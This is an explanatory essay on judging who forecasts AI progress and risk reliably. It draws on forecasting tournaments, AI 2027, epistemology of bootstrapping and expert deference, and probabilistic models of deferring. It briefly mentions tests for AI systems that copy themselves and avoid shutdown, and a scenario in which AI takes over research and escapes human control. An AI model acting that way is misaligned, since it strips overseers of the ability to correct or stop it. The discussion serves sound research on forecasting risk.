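Researchers could test the two groups on a few hundred less drastic events that each have a small chance of happening, such as the failure of a particular bank, to find out whose small probabilities tend to be accurate. People are bad at giving small probabilities. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a millionth as high as those from people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because they were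 more used to probabilities or had thought about the risks before. But if the format changed their answers by even a factor of ten, that would be more than the difference between 3% and 0.4%.

### Good records and luck

Luck can produce much more impressive records than the coin-tossers' five correct answers. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer of AI forecasting software turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Someone who started with $35 and doubled all his money with each win on a fair coin toss would pass that total after 16 wins in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536, so if 300,000 people tried it, four or five would succeed on average.

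The developer may well be skilled, since his business is forecasting. But we have heard of him because he did so well, and his return would be much stronger evidence of skill if somebody had picked him out before he started.

The usual way to tell skill from luck is to test the winners again. If 1,000 equally skilled people enter a contest, ten will finish in the top 1%, but each of those ten has only a 1% chance of doing so again the next year. So someone who finishes there twice is probably better than average.

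This remedy works less well for AI, because the same cause can affect results for several years. If AI progress is fast in both 2025 and 2026, our enthusiast will look good in both years. He might have become an enthusiast because he saw what was coming, or because his friends were enthusiasts. We couldn't tell which from a second good year, unless that year's questions included some on which enthusiasm led to the wrong answer.

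People who volunteer to forecast AI often have similar views, which makes the problem worse. The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who made predictions about that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If such a group does well in a year of fast progress, everyone in it gets some credit, including those who merely picked up their views from the others.

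One reader of the Institute's announcement tried to find out what forecasters with repeated success think about AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander had named several forecasters who did well in his contests two years running or otherwise seemed skilled. At least three of them (the forecasting team Samotsvety, the combined forecast of the Metaculus community and one individual) gave higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk than the average superforecaster. If this pattern held across many contests, it would be a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously. But the reader admits that the sample is tiny, that the forecasters may have influenced one another, and that he was more likely to notice the pattern because he is also concerned about AI risk.

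### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion did not settle who was right either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much in four months, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Some participants later complained that the discussion took place in slow comment threads among mostly anonymous strangers, and that many people dropped out.

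In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who could also talk by video. Its paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by staff of the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

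The median concerned participant began by estimating a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion didn't cause all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so it's unlikely that they disagreed just because they had misunderstood each other.

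The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said they would worry more if testers demonstrated this, while the concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years of progress passed without it.

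For the median pair of participants, one from each group, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. The Institute calculated that learning the answer to this question could be expected to reduce the gap to about 21.5 points, or by just over 5%. If the participants found more questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would need about 13 to close half of it. They would probably need more in practice, because the questions overlap. For example, a system that could avoid being shut down would probably have other worrying abilities.

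The groups disagreed less about some often-debated questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within 1,000 years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But they differed widely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

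The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, pointing out, for example, that many large mammals died out when humans arrived on their continents. So they disagreed partly about what kind of evidence to use for such a question, and a forecaster who is excellent at weighing news reports may never have had to decide that.

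### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between superforecasters and experts, though where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy had similar views on average, so a forecaster's profession is little guide to what she predicts, let alone to whether she is right.

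The panel disagrees much more within each group than experts and superforecasters disagree with each other. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI systems to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030. The researchers plan to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and then look at what they believe about other topics. This would be more informative than comparing experts with superforecasters, if the researchers also check whether the same people stay accurate on later questions.

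The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's June 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In this case, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress.

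The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on one question that may soon have an answer. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people see them. In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on this test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). If AI systems pull clearly ahead before 2028, all three groups will again have underestimated the pace of progress, but this time the superforecasters will have been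 the closest.

The track records of AI forecasting systems can go out of date quickly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional human forecasters with the ten best AI systems in a regular contest run by Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals were clearly ahead, by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026 they were ahead by only 0.26 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than 90% of the time. The 2025 results were good evidence about the systems tested then, but those systems were no longer the best available.

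*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas the forecasts in the 2022 tournament had underestimated it. The scenario described month by month how AI might develop into something far beyond human abilities within a few years. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that the progress they could measure was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At that rate, a development the scenario predicted two years after publication would take about three. Still, the scenario correctly anticipated rapid progress when many people expected much less.

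We should be cautious about this grade because the people who wrote the scenario also did the grading, and they had to decide how to count vague predictions. The events that made *AI 2027* famous, in which AI systems take over AI research and people lose control of them, also come later than 2025. Accuracy about 2025 doesn't show that the scenario is right about those later events.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration, and that no independent group has tested the most influential models of AI progress. Language models drafted this RAND report, and people checked and revised it. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, within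 about a year. A change that large makes it hard to have much confidence in either date, even though new evidence can justify a big revision. The report adds that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often disagree sharply about both timing and risk.

### From months to decades

All of these results cover short periods. To use them to decide whom to believe about 2100, we need to assume that people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over decades.

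Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts beyond the shortest questions. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Some habits that help with short-range questions, such as looking up how often similar things have happened and changing one's mind in small steps, should help with longer ones too. But 300 days is less than a year, and the superforecasters in the tournament had earned their records on questions about events at most two years away.

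Researchers who hope to show that longer forecasts are possible have chosen favourable subjects. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looks at forecasts of whether countries' borders would change and whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Both rarely change, and experts know a good deal about their causes, so forecasters had a "sporting chance". AI changes quickly, and nobody has seen a system far more capable than humans, so success on those subjects would be weak evidence that people can forecast AI.

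Skill can also fail to carry over between questions that cover the same period. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if that party won. People may transfer their skills better than these systems did, but the example shows that we have to test for transfer.

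The Institute looked for transfer in its own tournament. It divided the participants into four groups according to their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible. (Participants who were good at predicting *other participants'* answers did give lower estimates of risk, but that is a different skill.)

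This result doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes any connection between skill and people's estimates of AI risk harder to detect. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be only 0.2. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so someone could have scored well by being right about other subjects, such as carbon capture.

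A correlation between accuracy and estimates of AI risk would not have shown who was right about the risk either. If the most accurate participants had given lower estimates, they might have been right, or they might just tend to expect little change. That tendency helps with most short-range questions but would be disastrous if AI did change everything.

Another reason the results favour neither side is that, according to the tournament's report, the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. When two people give an event the same probability, the outcome can't show which of them is the better judge of it. The sceptic who says 0.4% and the expert who says 3% may get identical scores for years, because the events they disagree about come later.

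The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The researchers will also be able to check by then whether the people who were accurate in 2024 and 2025 were still accurate five years later, which would be the tournament's first direct evidence on whether skill lasts.

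Even a 9 to 1 result would mostly be about how soon powerful AI arrives. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration already thought it would probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 100.

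## Can reliability be established before the outcomes are in?

Vera can't wait until 2045 to find out whether she is reliable, and neither can anyone who has to decide soon whether to rely on her. She might try to check her forecasts herself. Other people might look at how well she argues, who agrees with her and what she stands to gain.

### A gauge that agrees with itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has no reason to think that it is or isn't. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the reading matches what is in it. The next day it reads "half", and she notes another match. After many days the gauge appears to have a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

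Roxanne has no real evidence that the gauge is reliable, because she has compared it only with itself. She could have checked it with a dipstick, as Briesen suggests in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Philosophers call her reasoning *bootstrapping*. It is awkward for process reliabilism because each step seems justified by the theory's own standards. Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and so are deduction and generalizing from many cases.

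Vera would be bootstrapping if she scored her predictions on open questions by her own judgment. For example, she might predict that no hospital will run entirely on AI systems before 2040, ask herself whether one will, decide that none will, and mark her prediction correct.

The mistake is harder to see with probabilities. Suppose Vera works out what score to expect on her 100 forecasts from the earlier example before any of them come due. She thinks nine in ten of her 90% forecasts will come true, half of her 50% forecasts, and so on. She therefore expects perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.122, which is exactly what she will get. Her overconfident colleague uses the same method and expects to score 0.09 on his 90% forecasts, but only 60% of them will come true, so he will score 0.33. Someone who says 99% every time expects to score about 0.01. Forecasters who grade themselves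 this way expect better scores the more confident they are.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this kind of check a "no-lose investigation". Roxanne knows before she starts that nothing she finds will count against the gauge, so nothing she finds should count in its favour either. In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to talk about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and by making up convincing stories if he hasn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king would have heard similar ones if the rumour were false, so they give him no reason to believe it.

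Vera could fail some checks today. She might give an event a 30% chance of happening by 2040 but only a 25% chance by 2045. These can't both be right, since anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2045. Or she might give the same event a 1% chance when asked for a percentage and "one in 10,000" when asked for odds. Mistakes like these would be evidence against her method, but passing the checks would be only weak evidence for it, because a careful person with badly mistaken views about AI could pass them too.

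### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects everyone who accepts *basic knowledge*, not just reliabilists. Basic knowledge is knowledge from a source that the knower doesn't already know to be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with a table that looks red. Suppose someone can know by looking that the table is red. She can then deduce that it isn't a white table under a red light, although she has never checked the lighting. This seems too easy, so Cohen called it the *problem of easy knowledge*.

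Vera could dismiss her rivals just as easily. If she knows that no automated hospital will open before 2040, she can deduce that the rival who expects one in 2032 is wrong. After doing the same with his other predictions, she could conclude that he is a poor forecaster without checking anything.

Cohen's dilemma is that we must either accept easy knowledge or face scepticism. The obvious way to avoid easy knowledge is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But they would then need another source to check the first, and a third to check that one, so it is hard to see how anyone could come to know anything.

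Some reliabilists accept that Roxanne can learn in this way that her gauge is reliable, and argue that this isn't as bad as it sounds. Briesen finds problems with every version of this reply, and Kallestrup argues that bootstrapping arguments involve a general kind of circularity.

Briesen thinks it is more promising to deny that bootstrapping is a reliable process. Drivers can use it with broken gauges as easily as with good ones, so it often leads to false conclusions. Vogel had asked how the whole process could be unreliable if every step is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg answers that Roxanne goes wrong at the last step, when she generalizes from the matches, because this breaks a rule against feedback in inductive reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies that Weisberg forbids too much and that milder restrictions would protect reliabilism.

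A rule about generalizing can't be the whole answer, though, because Titelbaum describes a driver who doesn't need to generalize. She already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single "match" seems to prove that it is always right.

Other reliabilists try to keep basic knowledge while avoiding the unwelcome result. Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005) offers solutions that place no special limits on what people can deduce from basic knowledge. In *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* (2013), Becker argues that the problem comes from too crude an idea of reliability.

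None of these replies helps Vera find out whether she is reliable. If bootstrapping is legitimate when the underlying method is good, she may use it and her overconfident colleague may not, but neither can tell which position they are in. If it is never legitimate, she can't use it. Briesen accepts a similar limit. On his view, a reliabilist can say that people's ordinary beliefs are justified, but can't use circular reasoning to answer a sceptic who doubts that this claim is itself justified.

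### What a minister can find out

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their ability, their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose again that Vera tells a minister there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2045, and the minister's next visitor says the chance is 5%.

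The minister could begin with her visitors' arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson can't tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. The minister can look up how much companies say they will spend on computing, but she can't tell whether today's training methods will keep producing better systems. Most of the claims she would need to check to decide which visitor to believe are esoteric.

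She could still watch them debate. Goldman thinks that if one of them answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first has more expertise, even for a listener who can't judge the answers. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Debates about AI also may not produce a clear winner, and the adversarial collaboration ended with the two sides about as far apart as before. A debate would probably count against Vera, who can say so little about how she reaches her numbers that a worse forecaster could easily out-argue her.

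The minister might look at credentials instead. Universities award degrees for mastering the methods and facts that examiners consider fundamental, so Goldman treats a degree as a sign that other experts agree with its holder on the basics. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can do research on learning algorithms, but not that she can predict when those algorithms will replace accountants. Goldman also mentions Robyn Dawes's argument that the expertise of mental-health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

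Willaime (2015), in *Le problème du novice et des deux experts en épistémologie sociale*, asks who should assess the people who assess the experts. Goldman answers that a few experts can prove themselves through their track records and then vouch for others, including people they have trained. Nobody yet has a record of long-range AI forecasts that could start such a chain. Superforecasters earn that title through their track records on questions about the next year or two.

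Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. Still, a reader with no other evidence should be more cautious about the company-funded reports.

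Many people who forecast AI have something at stake. An employee whose shares rise when investors expect powerful AI has a reason to predict it. A charity that raises money to prevent AI disasters has a reason to think they are likely, and a professor who has argued for years that current methods will fail would be embarrassed if they succeeded. If Vera has no such stake and the other visitor does, the minister has some reason to prefer her, but a weak one, because millions of people who know nothing about AI have no stake in it either. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to notice.

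### When another voice adds nothing

The minister could also count how many people agree with each visitor. Goldman shows when this is a mistake by describing a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows what he thinks learns nothing more by asking them.

Suppose a well-known researcher predicts that AI systems will do most software work by 2040, and that she was 60% likely to predict this if it is true and 30% likely if it is false. Her prediction then doubles the odds that it is true, so a minister who thought it 50% likely should now think it 67% likely.

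A second person then makes the same prediction. Let X and Y stand for the two people's predictions, and H for the claim that they are right. Together, the predictions multiply the odds by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first ratio is 2. The second depends on how likely Y was to agree with X if the claim is true, compared with if it is false. The table shows three possibilities for Y.

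| Second person | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Odds multiplied by | Minister's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 80% | 80% | 2 | 67% |
| Critical reader | 90% | 60% | 3 | 75% |
| Independent researcher | 60% | 30% | 4 | 80% |

The follower doesn't always agree with the researcher, but he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The follower's agreement adds no evidence that she is right, and a hundred followers like him would add none either. The critical reader's agreement does add evidence, even though he got the idea from her, because he looks for objections she may have missed and sometimes finds a good one.

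A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose the researcher and 100 followers make the prediction, and two independent researchers, each as reliable as she is, reject it. Her prediction doubles the odds and each rejection halves them, so the minister should give it a 33% chance of being true.

Many AI forecasters read the same papers and one another's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, many of the experts had ties to the effective altruism movement, and the superforecasters may have picked up similar habits from the contests that earned them the title. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people agreeing suggests. But people who have influenced one another aren't necessarily followers in Goldman's sense. To treat them as followers, the minister would need reason to think they would have agreed just as readily if the claim were false.

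Agreement between opponents may be better evidence of reliability. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, reports an argument by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that experts' disagreement about some questions gives laypeople a reason to trust them where they agree. For example, the two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100. Since they disagreed so sharply about the danger, they probably weren't just copying one another.

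### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, but it's unclear how a layperson could use them. If the minister can't tell whether an expert's present answers are right, she may not be able to tell whether the expert's earlier answers were right either.

His solution is that an esoteric claim, which only experts can judge, can later become exoteric, meaning that laypeople can judge it too. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. If someone keeps making esoteric claims that everyone can later see were right, laypeople can conclude that she has special knowledge, even if they never understand it.

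For a minister who has to decide in 2028, the day on which anyone can check Vera's forecast for 2045 will come too late.

But we don't have to wait until 2130 to trust astronomers' eclipse prediction for Santa Fe, because they have correctly predicted many earlier eclipses with the same methods. So the distance to 2045 is only part of the difficulty with Vera's forecast. The other part is that nobody has seen her method succeed on earlier questions of the same kind.

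It isn't always clear which questions are of the same kind. In Willaime's example, a French politician has to decide whether to support leaving the euro and gets conflicting advice from two economists. In 2008, one predicted five years of growth and the other predicted the financial crisis. If their other forecasts show the same pattern, the politician should prefer the economist who is usually right. Willaime points out that relying on her track record assesses the person, not the process by which she reached her beliefs.

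A forecaster's method affects which of her predictions about AI her track record supports. Suppose she predicts next year's benchmark scores very accurately by extending trend lines. Her record would be a good reason to trust her on the following year's scores, but not on how governments will react to AI in 2045, because she can't work that out by extending the same lines.

Willaime also asks what to do about an expert who is often wrong for good reasons, or often right by chance. An expert's success is less likely to be luck if the record is long or the questions have many possible answers. Goldman gives the example of landing a spacecraft on the moon, which engineers could hardly have managed by guessing. Someone who picks at random from the next 60 months has a 1 in 60 chance of naming the month in which a system will pass some test, which is close to the chance of calling six coin tosses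 in a row. A minister could therefore learn more from a few precise forecasts, if the forecasters had made them early enough, than from the same number of yes-or-no answers.

### People who admit they don't know

Skipper proposes another kind of evidence that laypeople can use, which he sums up as "people worth trusting admit to what they don't know". In one example, a reporter at a press conference asks a foreign minister whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, and she says she doesn't know. The reporter then asks whether a certain policy would work, and she says yes. Skipper argues that her first answer is a reason to trust the second slightly more.

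Let *p* be what an adviser asserts and *q* be something else, which she admits she doesn't know. Skipper's claim is that

P(*p* | she asserts *p* and admits ignorance about *q*) > P(*p* | she asserts *p*).

He proves that this holds if three conditions are met:

- If *p* is false, an adviser who admits ignorance about *q* is less likely to assert *p*.
- Her admission isn't evidence against *p*.
- Her admission doesn't make her less likely to assert *p*.

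The argument depends mostly on the first condition. This condition is plausible because someone who admits ignorance once probably tries to avoid false claims in general.

The gain may be small. Suppose a prediction about AI has a 50% chance of being true, and forecasters in general would assert it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A listener who hears one of them assert it should be 67% confident. If forecasters who have admitted ignorance about something else would assert it 65% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false, a listener who hears one of them assert it should be 72% confident. Skipper claims only that there is usually *some* gain, and doesn't say how much.

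He also describes exceptions. A friend who is proud of his knowledge of nineteenth-century technology might admit that he doesn't know who the president of Switzerland is, but bluff about who invented the light bulb. Likewise, a company's spokesman could admit that he doesn't know who will win an election and still exaggerate what his company's next system will do. And if forecasters learn that admitting ignorance makes people trust them, the less honest ones will start doing it too.

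The heuristic also covers only outright assertions, and Vera mostly gives probabilities. Skipper says it can't simply be extended to hedged claims such as "I suspect he did it, but I don't know for sure". If we took every hedge as a sign of trustworthiness, we would have to trust the man who answers "50%" to everything. The heuristic might apply when Vera says flatly that no automated hospital will open before 2040, if she has also declined to guess what China's parliament will do. But it gives the minister no reason to prefer Vera's 50% to her rival's 5%.

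### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a score that doesn't depend on outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted one another's forecasts as well as events, and the organizers paid bonuses to those who predicted the forecasts accurately and also wrote persuasive explanations. The organizers could calculate these scores without waiting for 2100, and the Institute is testing whether the scores are an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts.

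There is some reason to hope that people who are good at predicting skilled forecasters' opinions are also good at predicting events. If skilled forecasters tend to be close to the truth, working out what they will say is a good way to get close to it too. Someone who understands the arguments on every side should also be better than most at predicting both events and opinions.

The participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk in the tournament. If skill at predicting others' views is a sign of reliability, this result supports the people who are less worried about AI.

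But the score may partly measure conformity. Suppose the typical participant puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, while Vera puts it at 20%. People often assume that others think much as they do. If the participants do this, those whose own estimate is 1% will predict the others' answers well and Vera will predict them badly, whatever the real risk is. If Vera realizes that her view is unusual, she can answer "1%" when asked what the others think and get as good a score. Her score would then be evidence that she understands the other participants, but not that her own estimate is right.

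The range of risks also makes it doubtful that the participants who best predicted opinion knew something special about AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics too, so the result may have more to do with how people approach unlikely disasters in general. If the score identified better forecasters of events, we might also expect those who did best on the questions with known answers to give lower estimates of risk. The Institute found no clear sign of this, though its test was weak.

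Organizers could reduce the effect of conformity by asking participants to predict the views of people they disagree with, as well as the typical answer. A participant who estimates 1% would have to predict what those who estimate 20% think about next year's benchmarks, or what would change their minds. A good score would be better evidence that she understood the arguments for the view she rejects, but it wouldn't show that she was right to reject it.

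## How should people defer when they cannot identify the reliable forecaster?

Ines runs a small accounting firm and worries that an attack by an AI system will destroy the firm's records before 2040. She can't judge the danger herself, so she wants to *defer*, which means to let another person's opinion settle or shift her own because of who holds it. She has found ten people, including Vera, who publish forecasts about such attacks, but she has no evidence about which of them are reliable.

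The advice to defer to experts faces a dilemma, as Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts*. If "experts" means people whom the public treats as authorities, Ines can easily find them giving interviews and sitting on committees, but deferring to them can be a mistake because they may be misinformed, biased or dishonest. If "experts" means people who really are reliable, the advice is good, but Ines can't follow it because she doesn't know who they are.

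Worsnip suggests a possible compromise in which we treat someone as an expert if the public does and we have no strong reason to think that person unreliable. This policy is reasonable for climate science, where most publicly recognized experts agree. It helps Ines much less, because the publicly recognized experts on AI disagree. It would also never lead her to Vera, whom the public does not see as an expert.

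### Two rules for deferring

"Defer to the experts" can mean either that you should defer to whoever is reliable, or that you should give each person's opinion as much weight as your evidence about their reliability supports.

Suppose Ines's brother Leo believes everything Vera says because he likes her voice. He follows the first rule by deferring to a reliable forecaster, but he breaks the second, because a pleasant voice is no evidence of reliability. Ines gives all ten forecasters equal weight. She follows the second rule, because she has no evidence that favours any of them, but she breaks the first, because she gives Vera no extra weight.

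*Gnostic Disagreement Norms* distinguishes between which attitude to a disagreement would be good to have and what a person ought to do about it. The first rule concerns which attitude would be good. A historian in 2060 could use it to say that Leo ended up trusting the right person, but Ines can't use it to make up her mind in 2026. Only someone who already has good evidence about who is reliable can follow it deliberately, and everyone else can conform to it only by luck.

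Anyone, including Vera, can at least try to follow the second rule, but they won't always succeed, because people can misjudge their own evidence. Ines, for example, might give a forecaster's confident manner too much weight. *Disagreement Without Transparency* (2013) argues that people can't be sure of having access to any fact, even one about their own minds, and concludes that we shouldn't expect a fully satisfying rule about disagreement. If that is right, the second rule has the same kind of fault as the first. The fault is much less serious in practice, though, because Ines can recheck her evidence about the ten forecasters this afternoon but can't check the events of 2040.

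### Replacing one's own reasons

Some philosophers think that a person who has found an authority should stop weighing the question for herself, which Linda Zagzebski calls *preemption*. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she says that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. For example, if a doctor believes that a rash is harmless, her patient should believe it for that reason alone and set aside whatever he has read online. He would have the same reason to believe that the rash was dangerous if the doctor had said so.

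The usual argument for preemption is that it makes people more accurate. Lange (2025) sets it out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* while discussing whether people should treat some AI systems as authorities. Suppose the doctor is right about 90% of rashes and the patient about 70%. If he follows her opinion on four rashes out of five, chosen at random, and his own on the fifth, he will be right about 86% overall. If he always followed hers, he would be right about 90%.

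The patient could improve on this if he could spot some of the doctor's mistakes. Worsnip reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that preemption gives the wrong result when an authority says something obviously absurd. If the doctor prescribes 500 tablets a day, the patient should start thinking for himself again. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which people treat the authority's opinion as a strong reason and weigh it with their other reasons. On his version, they should normally defer, but should reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the authority has proved reliable, or if an equally reliable authority disagrees.

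Both views assume that the patient knows who the authority is. Lange defines preemption for a "recognised" authority, and *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) describes it as a response to *realizing* that an authority believes something. Zagzebski also requires me to judge that I would do better by believing the authority than by working things out myself. Ines may well think this is true of one of the ten forecasters, but she can't tell which one, and she can't replace her own reasons with ten conflicting opinions.

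Someone who chooses the forecaster whose views on AI sound most sensible to her is letting her own opinions about AI decide who the authority is, when the authority was supposed to replace those opinions. Worsnip describes picking the experts who hold the view one already wanted as a clear case of motivated reasoning.

Michael Huemer thinks that laypeople should suspend judgment when experts disagree widely, because a layperson would be foolish to think she could settle a question that the experts can't. This is good advice about whether to *believe* that an attack will happen. But Ines also has to decide whether to pay for protection, and for that she needs a probability. She can't avoid the decision by suspending judgment, because doing nothing is one of her options.

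### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers who work with probabilities have tried to say exactly what deferring to someone involves. A popular answer, called *Reflection*, is that Ines should adopt the expert's probabilities when she learns what they are. Let π stand for Ines's probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities. Reflection says that for every claim *q*,

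π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q*).

So if Ines learns that the expert's probabilities are ρ, and ρ gives an attack a 70% chance, she should give it 70% too.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why this breaks down for a *modest expert*, one who is unsure whether her own opinions deserve deference. Suppose that either Vera or her rival is the better forecaster, and Ines wants to defer to whichever of them it is. Vera is 90% sure that she is the better one. If Ines supposes that Vera is better, she must be 100% sure of it under that supposition. But Reflection requires her to adopt all of Vera's opinions, including the 90%. She can't do both, so if Reflection were right, she couldn't defer to anyone who might have doubts of this kind, which would exclude most of the people worth listening to.

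*New Reflection* avoids the contradiction. It tells Ines to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that she was the expert:

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q* | P = ρ).

If Vera learned that she was the better forecaster, she would be 100% sure of it as well, and she and Ines would agree.

However, New Reflection allows Ines to "defer" to someone she knows to be wrong. Suppose Vera and her rival are each 80% sure that the *other* is the better forecaster, and Ines thinks each is equally likely to be better. She satisfies New Reflection because the better forecaster, if told that they were better, would become certain of it. But she shouldn't let the better forecaster place a £1 bet for her on which of the two is better. The better forecaster would always bet on the other one and lose £1, while Ines would break even on average by picking one herself. On this question, the better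 forecaster is an *anti-expert*, a person whose opinions favour the false answer.

### Letting someone else decide

Dorst and colleagues start from this bet. They propose that Ines defers to an expert if, for any decision she might face, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

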